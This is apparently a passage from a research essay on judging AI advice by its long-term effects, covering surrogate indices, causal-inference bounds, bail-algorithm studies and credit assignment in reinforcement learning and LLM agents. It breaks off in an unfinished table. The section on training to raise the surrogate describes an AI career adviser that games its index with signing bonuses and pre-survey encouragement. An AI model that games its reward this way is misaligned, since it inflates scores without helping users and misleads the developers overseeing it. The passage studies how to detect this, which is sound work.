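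The belief that reversals are rare rests largely on professional experience. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence, and that companies usually stop experiments early when the results look very bad, which leaves little data on how harmful effects develop. They conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even a few long-term experiments can show whether an index works, but learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components.

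### From returning users to good decisions

Most of the evidence from platforms is about predicting whether people will keep using a service. As with the recommender systems described earlier, continued use doesn't necessarily mean the service is good for them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A platform can therefore become good at predicting retention without learning much about its users' lives.

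For a career adviser, higher retention could even indicate worse outcomes, because a user who has found work she likes has little reason to come back, and one who regrets her move may return every week.

The developer therefore needs a late outcome closer to what users wanted from the advice, and early measurements that predict it. The right measurements depend on how the advice is supposed to work. In Moving to Opportunity, an index that included college attendance would probably have predicted some of the younger children's later gain, which their earliest earnings did not show. For the electrician, the number of local firms still hiring might help predict whether his higher pay will last.

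Some value choices may have no early signs that reliably predict their later outcomes. After one year, the accountant cannot say how she will feel, once her children have grown up, about having taken the risk, and older people's answers may not apply to her. The British trial of AI advice was also far too short to supply the long-run data needed to build an index.

### When the AI learns to raise the surrogate

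So far the developer has used the surrogate only to measure the adviser. If the developer also trains the adviser to raise the surrogate, the training may break the relation between early and late results. Economists call a general form of this problem Goodhart's law.

Athey and colleagues use adverts to show how an early measurement can stop predicting a later outcome. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. But a clickbait advert gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. Similarly, schools that teach to the test can raise scores without improving the skills that used to accompany high scores. A participant in the platform workshop gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day seven predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification on day seven.

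The career adviser could do the same with the linear index described earlier. If it steers people towards jobs with a £3,000 signing bonus, their first-year pay rises and the index predicts a gain of 1.5 points after ten years, even if the bonus makes no lasting difference. If it sends people an encouraging message the day before the one-year survey and their answers rise by 5 points, the index predicts another 2 points. The adviser could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

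Even without such tricks, the index tends to overstate the late effect of the advice that scores highest. Suppose the true late effects of different kinds of advice and the index's errors both follow bell curves centered on zero, with the same spread. The top-scoring advice will then tend to have a large positive error as well as a good effect, and on average only half of its predicted gain will be real. An adviser that can invent new kinds of advice may produce some with errors much larger than any in the old data.

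An index can still be a better target than a raw early result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers a company should target. Rules aimed at revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, while a surrogate index gave better results. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index and true long-term revenue had little statistical power. The rules also only selected customers, which leaves much less room for exploiting errors than training a model that can output any text.

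Using several early measurements makes the index harder to exploit. Athey and colleagues suggest combining clicks with time spent on the website, since clickbait raises clicks more than time spent. But an AI trained on both may learn to raise both. A developer can keep some measurements out of training, such as whether the user's new employer is still paying her on time, and check whether they improve along with the index. If the index rises and they don't improve, the AI has probably learned to raise the index without helping the user.

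The developer also has to keep following some randomly assigned users of each version until the late outcome arrives, because a newer version may exploit the index in ways the old one did not. To detect this sooner, the developer can use the same early measurements to predict pay and satisfaction after four years as well. If the predicted four-year gains don't appear, the developer should stop training on the index without waiting for the tenth year.

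## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

An outcome alone doesn't show what effect the advice had, whether a developer waits for a late outcome or predicts it from early measurements. The accountant can only guess how her life would have gone at the insurer, and the developer needs a better estimate than hers.

### One person, one result

Each user u has two potential outcomes. Y₁(u) is how she will be doing after a year if the adviser tells her to leave her job, and Y₀(u) is how she will be doing after a year if it makes no recommendation. The effect of the recommendation on her is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u). Nobody can observe this difference, because she either gets the recommendation or doesn't. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

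An effect is always relative to some alternative. Telling a user to leave might do a lot of good compared with telling her to stay, but no good compared with letting her talk it over with a friend.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that two situations are alike in every way that matters. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is sure the switch turned it on, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, they would be less sure. The assumption may be very reasonable, but nobody can test it directly.

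The other is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on an individual. The average effect is E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], the average result with the recommendation minus the average result without it. The two averages can come from different groups of users.

### What 600 successes can show

Suppose the adviser would tell 2,000 users to leave their jobs. The developer's software randomly chooses 1,000 of them to receive that recommendation, and the other 1,000 get none. After a year, 600 people in the first group are better off than when they asked, compared with 550 in the second. The estimated average effect of the recommendation is 5 percentage points. Chance could easily shift this estimate by 4 points in either direction, but assume here that it is exact.

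The recommendation may have helped 50 people and made no difference to the other 950, but the results fit a very different explanation equally well.

| Number of users per 1,000 | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|
| Better off only with the recommendation (helped) | 50 | 450 |
| Better off only without it (harmed) | 0 | 400 |
| Better off either way | 550 | 150 |
| Not better off either way | 400 | 0 |

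In both columns, 600 people are better off with the recommendation and 550 without it. If a is the number helped, b the number harmed and c the number who are better off either way, then a + c = 600 and b + c = 550, so a − b = 50. Since b cannot be negative, a is at least 50. Everyone the recommendation helped is among the 450 people (1,000 − 550) who would not have been better off without it, so a is at most 450.

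In general, if p₁ is the success rate with the recommendation and p₀ the rate without it, the share of people helped lies between max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀). Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that nobody can narrow these limits without more data or further assumptions. A larger trial would only measure the 600 and the 550 more precisely. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that randomisation gives no information about how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person. But only extreme cases reach the limits, so the true share is probably between them.

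The limits also apply to a single success. If a user was told to leave her job and is now better off, the chance that the recommendation caused this is between 8.3% (50/600) and 75% (450/600). It is exactly 8.3% if the recommendation harms nobody, but advice to leave a job probably harms some users. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a company responsible for an illness if exposure to its product more than doubled the risk, since the exposure then probably caused any given case. By that standard, we could be sure that the recommendation caused most of the successes only if fewer than 30% of users did well without it.

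Knowing more about the users can narrow the limits. Suppose half of them have savings, and the recommendation raises their success rate from 60% to 90% but lowers the other half's from 50% to 30%. The overall rates are still 60% with the recommendation and 55% without it, but now the recommendation must have harmed between 100 and 300 people per 1,000.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applied this method to a French experiment in job counselling for unemployed people. Switching from private to public counsellors slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without personal details, the data were consistent with the switch harming nobody. By including those details, Kallus could show that the switch must have harmed some people, though not which ones. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of what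 causes what can also narrow such limits.

A developer can improve the adviser without knowing its effect on each person. Kallus points out that giving every recognisable group the option with the better average result also minimises the number of people who get the option that is worse for them. In the example, that means recommending a move only to users with savings. The wide limits matter more when someone wants to credit or blame the adviser for what happened to one user, or to know how many people a change has hurt.

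### Finding a fair comparison

Randomly withholding the recommendation is the most reliable method, because chance alone decides who is in which group. The developer still has to choose carefully what the control group gets instead. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 75% of people given personal advice reported following it, but 59.5% of the control group, who had talked to the chatbot about their hobbies, also reported following advice. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show how either kind of chat compares with none.

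A trial of recommendations also measures the effect of being told to leave, not of leaving, because some users will ignore the recommendation and some in the other group will leave anyway.

The comparison is also valid only if one user's recommendation doesn't affect another user's result. If both groups apply for the same jobs, the recommendation might move 25 successes from one group to the other. The result would again be 600 against 550, but with no overall gain.

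When a developer cannot run a trial, it can compare users who got the recommendation with similar users who did not. This works if the developer has recorded everything that affects both whether users get the recommendation and how well they do later, which is difficult when users choose for themselves. Suppose that in another version of the service, half the users choose to see the recommendation. Of these, 70% do well, compared with 40% of those who choose not to see it. The recommendation appears to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points.

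If the users are otherwise like those in the trial, the trial can show how misleading this is. It found that 550 in 1,000 would do well if nobody saw the recommendation. The 500 people who chose not to look account for 200 of those successes, so 350 of the 500 who looked would have done well without it. The same number did well with it, so on average it made no difference to them. Tian and Pearl show that combining the two kinds of data can also narrow the limits for individuals. Only 150 of those who looked would have failed without the recommendation, so it can have caused at most 150 of their 350 successes, or 43%, instead of 75%.

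Recording more details about users does not always solve this problem. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music streaming service, in which researchers tried to reproduce the randomised results without randomisation. Even methods that adjusted in detail for differences between users often gave biased estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

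A third approach uses the adviser's own past decisions. If the adviser chose partly at random and its software logged the probability of each choice, the developer can estimate how a different policy would have done. It takes the cases where the adviser happened to do what the new policy would do, and counts each one in inverse proportion to its probability. For a policy π, the estimated average result is:

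V(π) = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ / e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)], summed over the cases where Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)

Here n is the number of logged cases, Xᵢ is the information the adviser had about user i, Aᵢ is what it recommended, Yᵢ is the result, and e is the probability that it would make that recommendation.

Suppose the log covers 1,000 users with savings and 1,000 without. The adviser told 80% of the first group and 20% of the second to leave, and the success rates after that advice were 90% and 30%, as before. The developer wants to know what the overall success rate would be if the adviser told everyone to leave.

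| Users told to leave | Number who did well | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with savings | 720 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 900 |
| 200 without savings | 60 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 300 |

The weighted total is 1,200 successes among 2,000 users, or 60%, which matches the trial. The unweighted success rate among those told to leave is higher, at 78% (780/1,000), because most of them had savings.

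Reweighting suits software better than people. A developer can program an adviser to choose between "leave" and "stay" with known probabilities, but a human counsellor cannot report the exact chance that she would have advised a client differently. Reweighting works only if every option has some chance of being chosen in every kind of case. If the adviser never tells users without savings to leave, no weight can make up for the missing results. If it tells one in a hundred of them to leave, each user who gets that advice counts as a hundred people, so a single lucky user can distort the estimate. Many developers can reduce this problem by combining the weights with a model that predicts results. Free text is also difficult to reweight because an adviser almost never writes exactly the same reply twice. The developer has to group replies by what they recommend, and then cannot measure the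 effect of their wording.

### The bail studies

Judges deciding on bail have to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date if released before trial. Researchers testing whether an algorithm would predict better can check its predictions only for the defendants whom judges released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, which arises wherever past decisions determine which results anyone sees.

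*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the problem of missing outcomes in small-loan decisions. When a human officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. But when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

Lakkaraju and colleagues got around this with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 200 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 170 reoffend. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and have the algorithm pick the 100 it rates most dangerous. If 60 of those reoffended, jailing all 100 would have left 800 people released and 140 reoffending, 30 fewer than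 under the strict judge. This calculation uses only observed outcomes. But the method works only if the judges' defendants are similar, and researchers cannot use it to test whether the algorithm would be right to release someone whom even the lenient judge jailed.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, among other methods, to estimate what an algorithm could achieve. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Since judges may care about more than the total number of crimes, the researchers also checked violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could reduce both. The algorithm would release some people who had stayed in jail, so these figures depend on estimates of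 what those people would have done if released.

*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) also uses the way New York City assigns bail judges. If a judge released almost everyone, researchers could see how almost all of that judge's defendants behave when released. Few judges are that lenient, but researchers can estimate what they would see by extending the trend across judges with different release rates. Correcting for the missing results this way made the researchers' predictions more accurate.

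*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomly chose the hearings at which a judge saw a computer-generated risk score and a recommendation. In each case, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a promise to return. Nobody could observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it, so the judge's total number of errors remained unknown. But the researchers could measure how the recommendation changed that total.

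To see why, suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the recommendation, the judge requires bail from 250, and 120 of those released without bail reoffend. With the recommendation, the figures are 260 and 110. Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released without bail. If 10 fewer of them are released without bail, 10 more must be among those required to post it. They account for all the extra bail decisions, so the number of people required to post bail unnecessarily does not change, and the judge makes 10 fewer errors in total.

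In the real trial, the recommendation did not reduce errors. The judge agreed with it in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 75% after seeing it. The researchers could calculate only limits on how well the tool would have done alone, because it would have released some defendants from whom the judge required bail. These cases made up only 7% to 10% of each group, so the limits were narrow enough to be useful. The limits suggested that the tool would do worse than the judge, mostly by requiring bail from people who would not have reoffended.

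The trial does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, because the Dane County tool was a simple formula based on age and criminal record, and the judge was free to ignore it. But simulating what an algorithm could achieve if everyone obeyed it is a poor way to predict what happens when people merely receive its advice.

The trial's method would also be hard to apply to the career adviser. It requires that the recommendation affect the result only through the decision, which is a reasonable assumption if defendants never learn what the judge saw. But the accountant knows what her adviser said. If the adviser's confidence made her work harder at the new firm, people who moved without that encouragement are not a fair guide to how she would have done in their position.

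### When there is only one society

None of these methods can measure the effect of a single decision on a whole society. Suppose a government closes its coal mines on an AI's advice. There is only one such country, so researchers can't use random assignment to create a comparison group that keeps its mines open.

A historian could compare the country with its own past. Holland says this kind of comparison requires that the result of the old option not depend on when anyone measures it, and that trying one option not change how the other works later. A light switch nearly meets both conditions, but a country meets neither, because the world economy changes from year to year and reopening a mine does not bring back the miners who moved away.

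Comparing a country that closes its coal mines with similar countries can help, but each country has its own elections and recessions, and neighbours may start selling coal to the country that closed its mines. A government could close the mines in randomly chosen districts first. This would show how closures affect a district while the rest of the country carries on as usual, but the effect may be very different when every district closes its mines at once.

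Widespread use of an AI adviser could create the same problem without any government decision. If most workers ask the same adviser whether to leave their jobs, its advice will change the job market even for workers who never use it, so there will be no unaffected group for comparison.

### Whether to trust an AI's simulation

An AI could also simulate what would have happened under the other option. This is a version of Holland's first solution, because it assumes that the simulated world resembles the real one in the ways that matter.

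The best argument for having an AI estimate what would have happened otherwise is that people already make such estimates badly. The career that the accountant imagines at the insurer may depend on how she feels that day. An AI could draw on the careers of thousands of accountants and give a range of possible lives with a probability for each. It could also work from the sealed record alone, without knowing how her move turned out.

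A developer can partly test such a simulation by having the AI predict, before a trial ends, how many people in the comparison group will be better off after a year. If it predicts 540 and the true number is 550, and it is about as accurate across many trials, the developer has good reason to trust its averages for similar decisions over similar periods. Such estimates would be especially useful where withholding advice is impractical.

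Accurate predictions about the option people chose are much weaker evidence. An AI could predict very well how people who leave their jobs will fare and still be wrong about how they would have fared by staying. Most of what it knows about staying comes from people who chose to stay, who may have had better bosses.

The AI that gave the advice is also a poor choice to simulate the alternative. If it underestimates how often small firms fail, it will recommend them too often. It will also imagine people doing too well at them, which makes the alternative look worse by comparison. A different model may not help much if it was trained on the same accounts of people's careers. Training an adviser on simulated results would also reward it for exploiting these errors.

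Even perfectly accurate averages would leave the effects on individual users unknown. One simulator might predict that the recommendation helped 50 users in 1,000 and harmed nobody, and another that it helped 450 and harmed 400. Both would predict 600 successes with the recommendation and 550 without it, so both would fit a trial's results equally well. If they gave different answers about whether the accountant would have been happy at the insurer, no trial could show which was right.

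For a decision about a whole society, there may not even be averages to check. A simulation of a country that kept its mines open might still help find consequences that the government had overlooked, or show which assumptions matter most. Its developers could test parts of it, such as how miners find new work, against earlier closures. But they would have no second country on which to test the whole simulation, and adding detail would not make it more likely to be true.

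## Tracing a distant outcome back to one action

Besides telling her to leave, the accountant's adviser chose which questions to ask, which risks to mention and whom she should call. She may also have gone back to it many times in the following years. A comparison group can show whether all this advice helped users on average, but the developer would have to vary the parts separately to find out which ones helped.

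Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a later result. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described it in 1961. Most methods since then come from reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions, receives rewards and learns to choose the actions that lead to more reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one attempt from start to finish is an episode.

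An action can be right without having contributed to the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes a task in which the first move settles the result. All later moves are equally good, so a winner's later moves were all correct even though they did nothing to help it win.

### Returns and discounting

The return is the total reward that follows an action. Learners usually discount it, which means they count later rewards for less:

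G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ the reward at the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and small changes in it greatly change how much distant rewards count. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the return over a long episode if each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.

| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 50 steps away | Weight of a reward 500 steps away | Noise in the return |
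|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | practically 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.7% | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 61% | 22.4 |

If one step is a week, 500 steps is nearly ten years. A developer who trained the career adviser with a discount factor of 0.99 a week would give almost no weight to the accountant's judgment ten years later.

Less discounting makes the return noisier because it includes more rewards unrelated to the action. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the noise about three times as large, so the learner needs about ten times as many episodes to detect an action whose benefit comes immediately. But if the benefit comes 500 steps later, it counts for 92 times as much at 0.999 as at 0.99, so the learner needs only about 1/850 as many episodes.

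*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) treats discounting purely as a way to reduce noise. Discounting applies a rule of thumb that recent actions deserve more of the credit, so the AI barely learns from late effects. A developer who raises the discount factor to capture those effects also gives the AI more to gain from influencing its later rewards, a problem discussed in a later section.

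### Credit from changes in a forecast

Suppose the adviser makes three choices for each user. It suggests either trying the new job part-time first or resigning immediately. It writes in either a warm or a plain tone. Finally, it suggests looking for customers either among former clients or through adverts. It makes each choice at random with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the user is glad of the move after a year and 0 if not. The tone makes no difference to the outcome, but users have a 90% chance of being glad if they get both the part-time and former-client suggestions, 50% if they get only one of these, and 10% if they get neither.

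One user was glad after the adviser chose the part-time trial, the warm tone and the former clients for her. A forecaster who knew these probabilities would have changed their forecast as follows.

| Event | Forecast before | Forecast after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser suggests a part-time trial | 50% | 70% | +0.2 |
| Adviser writes in a warm tone | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Adviser suggests former clients | 70% | 90% | +0.2 |
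| She turns out to be glad | 90% | 100% | +0.1 |

The credits add up to 0.5, the difference between the result and the original forecast. The last 0.1 is due to luck, because none of the adviser's choices raised the forecast from 90% to 100%.

The adviser has to learn these probabilities. The simplest way, called the Monte Carlo method, is to credit every choice with the whole return of its episode and average over many episodes. In this user's episode, the warm tone gets as much credit as the part-time trial, and only averaging over many users shows that the tone had no effect.

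Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988) introduced in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, compares each forecast with the next one instead of waiting for the result. If V(s) is the forecast return from situation s, and s′ is the situation one step later, the temporal-difference error is:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner then moves V(s) a small part of the way towards R + γV(s′). In the example, rewards before the end are 0 and γ is 1, so δ is the change in the forecast.

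This reduces noise, but a late reward is slow to affect early forecasts. If the adviser starts by forecasting 50% in every situation, the first success changes only the last forecast. The second-to-last forecast starts to change in a later episode, and so on. In the basic method, a reward that comes after 100 steps takes about 100 episodes to affect the first forecast. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the forecasts can grow exponentially with the delay.

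RUDDER avoids this by learning from whole episodes:

1. The developer collects finished episodes.
2. A neural network with a memory reads each episode from the beginning and, at every step, predicts the final return.
3. Each step receives the change in the prediction as its reward, as in the table.
4. If the last prediction was wrong, the difference is added at the end, so the total reward for the episode stays the same.

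Because the total is unchanged, the policy that was best under the original rewards remains the best. The learner now gets most of its reward when it takes the action that matters. In the Atari game Bowling, the researchers gave the whole score at the end of the episode, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. RUDDER learned faster than a standard method in 32 of 52 Atari games and slower in the other 20. Its advantage was clearest in games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that it struggles with very long sequences and that prediction errors can lead it to reward actions that did nothing.

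### Credit from looking back

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) start from the result. They ask how much likelier an action looks once the result is known. If π(a|x) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation x, and h(a|x, z) is the probability that it chose a given that the return turned out to be z, then by Bayes' rule:

h(a|x, z) / π(a|x) = P(z|x, a) / P(z|x)

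A ratio of 1 means the action was irrelevant to the result, and a ratio above 1 means it made the result more likely. In the example, the adviser suggests a part-time trial to 50% of all users but to 70% of those who turn out to be glad, so the ratio is 1.4. The adviser uses a warm tone with 50% of both groups, so the ratio for tone is 1. Among users already told to try the job part-time, the adviser suggests contacting former clients to 50% overall but to 64% of those who turn out to be glad, so the ratio is 1.29.

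To turn the ratio into credit, the learner multiplies the return by 1 − π/h. If the user is glad, the part-time trial gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.7, or 0.29. If the user isn't, it gets none because the return is 0. Since 70% of those who try the job part-time are glad, the average credit is 0.2, the same as the forecasting method gave. The two methods agree if their probabilities are right. Looking back may be easier, though, because the learner has to learn only which few actions could have led to a result, rather than predict everything an action could lead to.

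Harutyunyan and colleagues also offer a version that looks back from a later situation instead of from the return. Meulemans and colleagues found a serious flaw in it. The more detail a description of the situation contains, the more essential all the actions that led to it look. Suppose the adviser keeps a file on each user, and the file counts as part of the situation at the end of the year. This user's file shows that the adviser wrote to her in a warm tone. The probability that it did so, given the file, is 100%, so the ratio is 2 and the tone gets credit it doesn't deserve.

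Their solution is to look back from the reward itself, or from whatever produced it. They measure an action's contribution as:

w = P(rewarding outcome | x, a) / P(rewarding outcome | x) − 1

An action's contribution is the earlier ratio minus 1, so it is 0.4 for the part-time trial and 0 for the tone. In the test task, an agent must pick up a key at the start to reach a treasure 100 steps later, and it collects apples of varying value in between. The apples add noise that makes the key's value hard to detect. With exact contributions, the new method solved the task almost immediately, while the 2019 method did barely better than simple Monte Carlo learning.

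Looking back from the size of the reward is also less reliable when different causes can produce equal rewards. When the researchers gave the treasure the same value as some of the apples, the learner could no longer tell which had earned the reward, and its performance fell. A version that learned to recognise the objects behind the rewards kept working. Similarly, a user's score of 8 out of 10 for a career adviser could come from better pay or a kinder boss, so the developer should record why each user is glad as well as how glad they are.

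These methods average over many episodes and are less useful for identifying luck in a particular one. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) presents a method that instead replays an episode with some of its actions replaced, keeping the same chance events wherever the replay has not diverged from the original. The researchers tested it on a 100-step task in which the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Without other noise, several older methods learned the task as well or better. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the rewards, their method beat all the others, because the noise largely cancelled out between the original and the replay.

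### Agents built on language models

Language models now carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching the web or using a computer, and often receive feedback only at the end, on whether they succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey, counts 56 methods for assigning credit in the training of language models, more than half of them for agents.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common starting point. The model tries the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts succeed, each success scores +1 and each failure −1. Every action in an attempt gets the same score, including useless steps in a success and good steps in a failure.

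*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hindsight idea by showing the model the successful outcome and measuring the probability it then assigns to each action it took. The method adds this measure to the GRPO score, so that likelier actions get more credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, success rose from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Spreading credit across neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%.

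Other methods from 2026 find the important steps differently:

- *Self-Credit* (2026) has the model summarise its work and cite the turns that mattered. It then checks whether the cited actions appear in successful attempts more than in failed ones. It beat the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks.
- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the single step. The mixture depends on how unlikely the model's own response was. It had the highest average success rates of the methods compared on ALFWorld and WebShop.
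- *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a second model to judge single actions from final results, and reports gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five sets of tasks.

These gains come from tasks with a clear end, some of them very short. *VETTA* (2026) gives the example of an ALFWorld agent told to look at a book under a desk lamp. The agent went to the desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp. The three turns received credits of 1.5, 2.3 and 1.9, so picking up the book counted most. No published result comes close to showing that such methods can trace the course of someone's career back to one sentence in a chat.

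The hindsight scores may not measure causation. Tan and colleagues call their ratio a "causal filter", but *RELACE* (2026), which uses a similar comparison, describes its scores as showing relevance in retrospect rather than causal contribution, which seems more accurate. Harutyunyan and colleagues' ratio compares how often an action occurs among successes with how often it occurs overall. A language model that has been shown the ending only estimates the first frequency, and knowing the outcome may inflate that estimate, as it did when Fischhoff's students judged how likely a British victory had been.

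Tan and colleagues also divide by the average score of the actions in the attempt, not by how likely each action was beforehand. A greeting the adviser always uses would therefore start with a high score, even though it can't have affected the result. The method helps agents learn these tasks, but that doesn't mean its scores reliably show what caused a particular success.

The closest work to personal advice is *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to support people in distress. A final score can't show which turn of a conversation helped or hurt, so the method rewards each turn by how it changes the state of a simulated user. This solves the problem of assigning credit by relying on immediate reactions, so a turn that upsets someone today but helps them next month would lose credit. Anderson and colleagues describe a general danger that training drifts towards signals that are frequent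 and easy to measure when feedback on the real goal is rare and noisy.

### When other people and other systems act in between

In the invented example, a former client hired the accountant after her friend's firm closed. The adviser's recommendation contributed, since she probably would not have been looking for work without it. The friend also contributed by closing the firm, as did the client, who happened to need someone. The methods above treat other people as part of the environment and average over what they do. This is reasonable for learning how often a suggestion works, as long as people keep behaving in much the same way.

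Crediting a message with the change in the forecast that follows it is less reliable for explaining a single case. If a user happens to phone the accountant the day after she reads a message from the adviser, the forecast rises and the message gets the credit. Over many users, such coincidences cancel out if they are unrelated to what the adviser wrote. They won't cancel out if the adviser sends encouraging messages mainly to users who have just had good news that the forecaster doesn't know about.

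Several AI systems may also work together to produce one result. The simplest rule gives them all the same reward, so a system that did nothing useful learns as much from a success as the one that produced it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead removes one system, keeps the others fixed and measures how much the joint result changes.

Removing one system at a time fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the result. Suppose the friend's firm used one AI system to set prices and another to manage cash. The first set prices too low, the second left a tax bill unpaid, and either mistake alone would have closed the firm. Correcting only one mistake would not have saved it, so under this method neither system counts as a cause of the closure.

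The Shapley value, which Li and colleagues use, deals with this by averaging the effect of correcting each mistake over every possible order of corrections. Here the first correction achieves nothing and the second saves the firm. Each mistake comes second in half of the orders, so each system gets half the blame. But each system would also get half the blame if the firm closed only because both mistakes happened together.

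| | Blame from removing one system | Shapley share | What would have saved the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either mistake was enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | Correcting both |
| Both mistakes were needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | Correcting either |

The Shapley shares always add up to the whole loss, which makes them useful for dividing it, but they don't show what to fix, so a developer needs the individual corrections too. Training on many firms also helps, because in some of them the other system will have got its part right, making the effect of the remaining mistake visible.

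Nobody can rerun the accountant's ten years with one message changed, the way Li and colleagues can rerun an episode in a simulator. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) points out that even in reinforcement learning, a learner often has to assign credit from a single run, although the same actions might have led to a different outcome by chance.

The developer can pool users instead, but the effect of one message is probably small. Suppose a better version of one message raises the success rate from 50% to 50.5%. Detecting this takes about 157,000 users per version, by the formula used earlier to compare two advisers. The developer can test 200 messages on the same users by varying each one independently, but at the usual 5% significance level, about ten would appear to matter even if none did. The developer can more realistically trace outcomes to larger choices, such as whether to suggest a part-time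 trial. In the example, 30% of users told to resign immediately are glad of the move, compared with 70% of those told to try the job part-time. Detecting that difference takes only about 21 users per option.

### Credit for training and responsibility in a review

Assigning credit in training means deciding whether the AI should take an action more or less often in future. A reviewer deciding who was responsible for a loss has to consider other things, including what each party knew and was supposed to do. If the friend lied about how many customers the firm had, the adviser's recommendation still contributed to the accountant's loss. Training should make the adviser more careful about such claims, but most of the blame belongs to the friend.

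A system can also be at fault without earning negative credit. If an adviser never asks about customers and the firm turns out to have plenty, the adviser earns no negative credit, but a reviewer should still object to the omission. Similarly, the two systems that ruined the firm were both at fault, regardless of the contributions calculated by removing one at a time.

A developer should also keep the discount factor out of the review. With a factor of 0.99 a week, a loss after 500 weeks counts for 0.7% of the same loss now. Discounting may be a sensible way to reduce noise in training, but it doesn't justify treating the loss of a user's savings in the tenth year as minor.

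Credit also depends on what the action is compared with. Li and colleagues show this with an agent that needs 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Nearly every step deserves similar credit when the baseline is an agent that moves at random. But if the baseline agent already knows how to walk to the goal and only ignores walls, the steps after the door deserve almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

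In training, Li and colleagues compare each action with what the same policy usually does. Most of the other methods do something similar. Such comparisons can't detect a mistake that the AI always makes. If the adviser never asks anyone how many customers a new firm has, replacing its choice with its usual choice changes nothing, so the omission gets no blame however many users it harms. A reviewer who compares the adviser with a competent careers counsellor could notice the omission in the first transcript.

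## Putting a value on the observed outcome

Methods for assigning credit divide up a reward, but someone first has to decide how large the reward should be. Anderson and colleagues point out that these methods don't help choose the goal, which "still has to be specified upstream".

### What waiting settles

A rater who scores career advice at the end of the chat has to answer a factual question and a value question together: what will happen if the user follows the advice, and how good would that be? In symbols, the rater is estimating

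V = Σ p(o) × v(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

where p(o) is the probability of an outcome and v(o) is how good it would be. After the outcome, a judge can set p to 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. But waiting supplies no values for v.

Suppose a user moves for a new job. She earns £6,000 more a year than if she had stayed, and she spends five fewer hours a week (260 a year) with her family. Everyone accepts both figures.

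| Value of an hour with her family | Value of the hours lost | Verdict on the move |
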